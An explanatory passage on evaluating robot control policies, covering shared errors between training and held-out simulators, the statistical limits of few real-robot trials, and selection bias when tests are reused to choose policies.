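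However engineers train a policy, they can check it in a held-out simulator, one that played no part in training. Suppose the two simulators give the scores

S₁ = R + c + e₁ and S₂ = R + c + e₂,

where c is an error they share. Their difference is e₁ − e₂, so a large drop in the second simulator reveals an error peculiar to one of them, but says nothing about c. The difference between the first simulator and reality is c + e₁, which includes both.

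Truong and colleagues saw such a drop with policies for the small A1 robot. The policies, trained with leg physics in Habitat, succeeded in 49.8 per cent of runs there and only 22.3 per cent in iGibson. This comparison gave a useful warning and did not require a real robot. But both simulators calculate contact with the Bullet engine, so it could not have exposed a mistake in Bullet.

Real trials include every mechanism, even unknown ones, but there are usually few trials. Spot completed all 15 runs with the policies trained on simple motion. If those runs were independent, a true failure rate as high as 18 per cent would still be consistent with that record at the 95 per cent confidence level. A fault that ruins one run in a hundred has a 14 per cent chance of appearing in 15 trials. In 10,000 runs of a held-out simulator, it would appear about a hundred times if the simulator can produce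 it.

Both tests lose value if engineers use them repeatedly to choose between policies. A held-out simulator then becomes part of the search, which starts to favour policies that benefit from its errors. Real trials have no simulator error, but luck can still decide which policy scores best. If ten policies each succeed half the time and engineers test each one ten times, the best result will average about 74 per cent, although the winning policy would still average 50 per cent in fresh trials.
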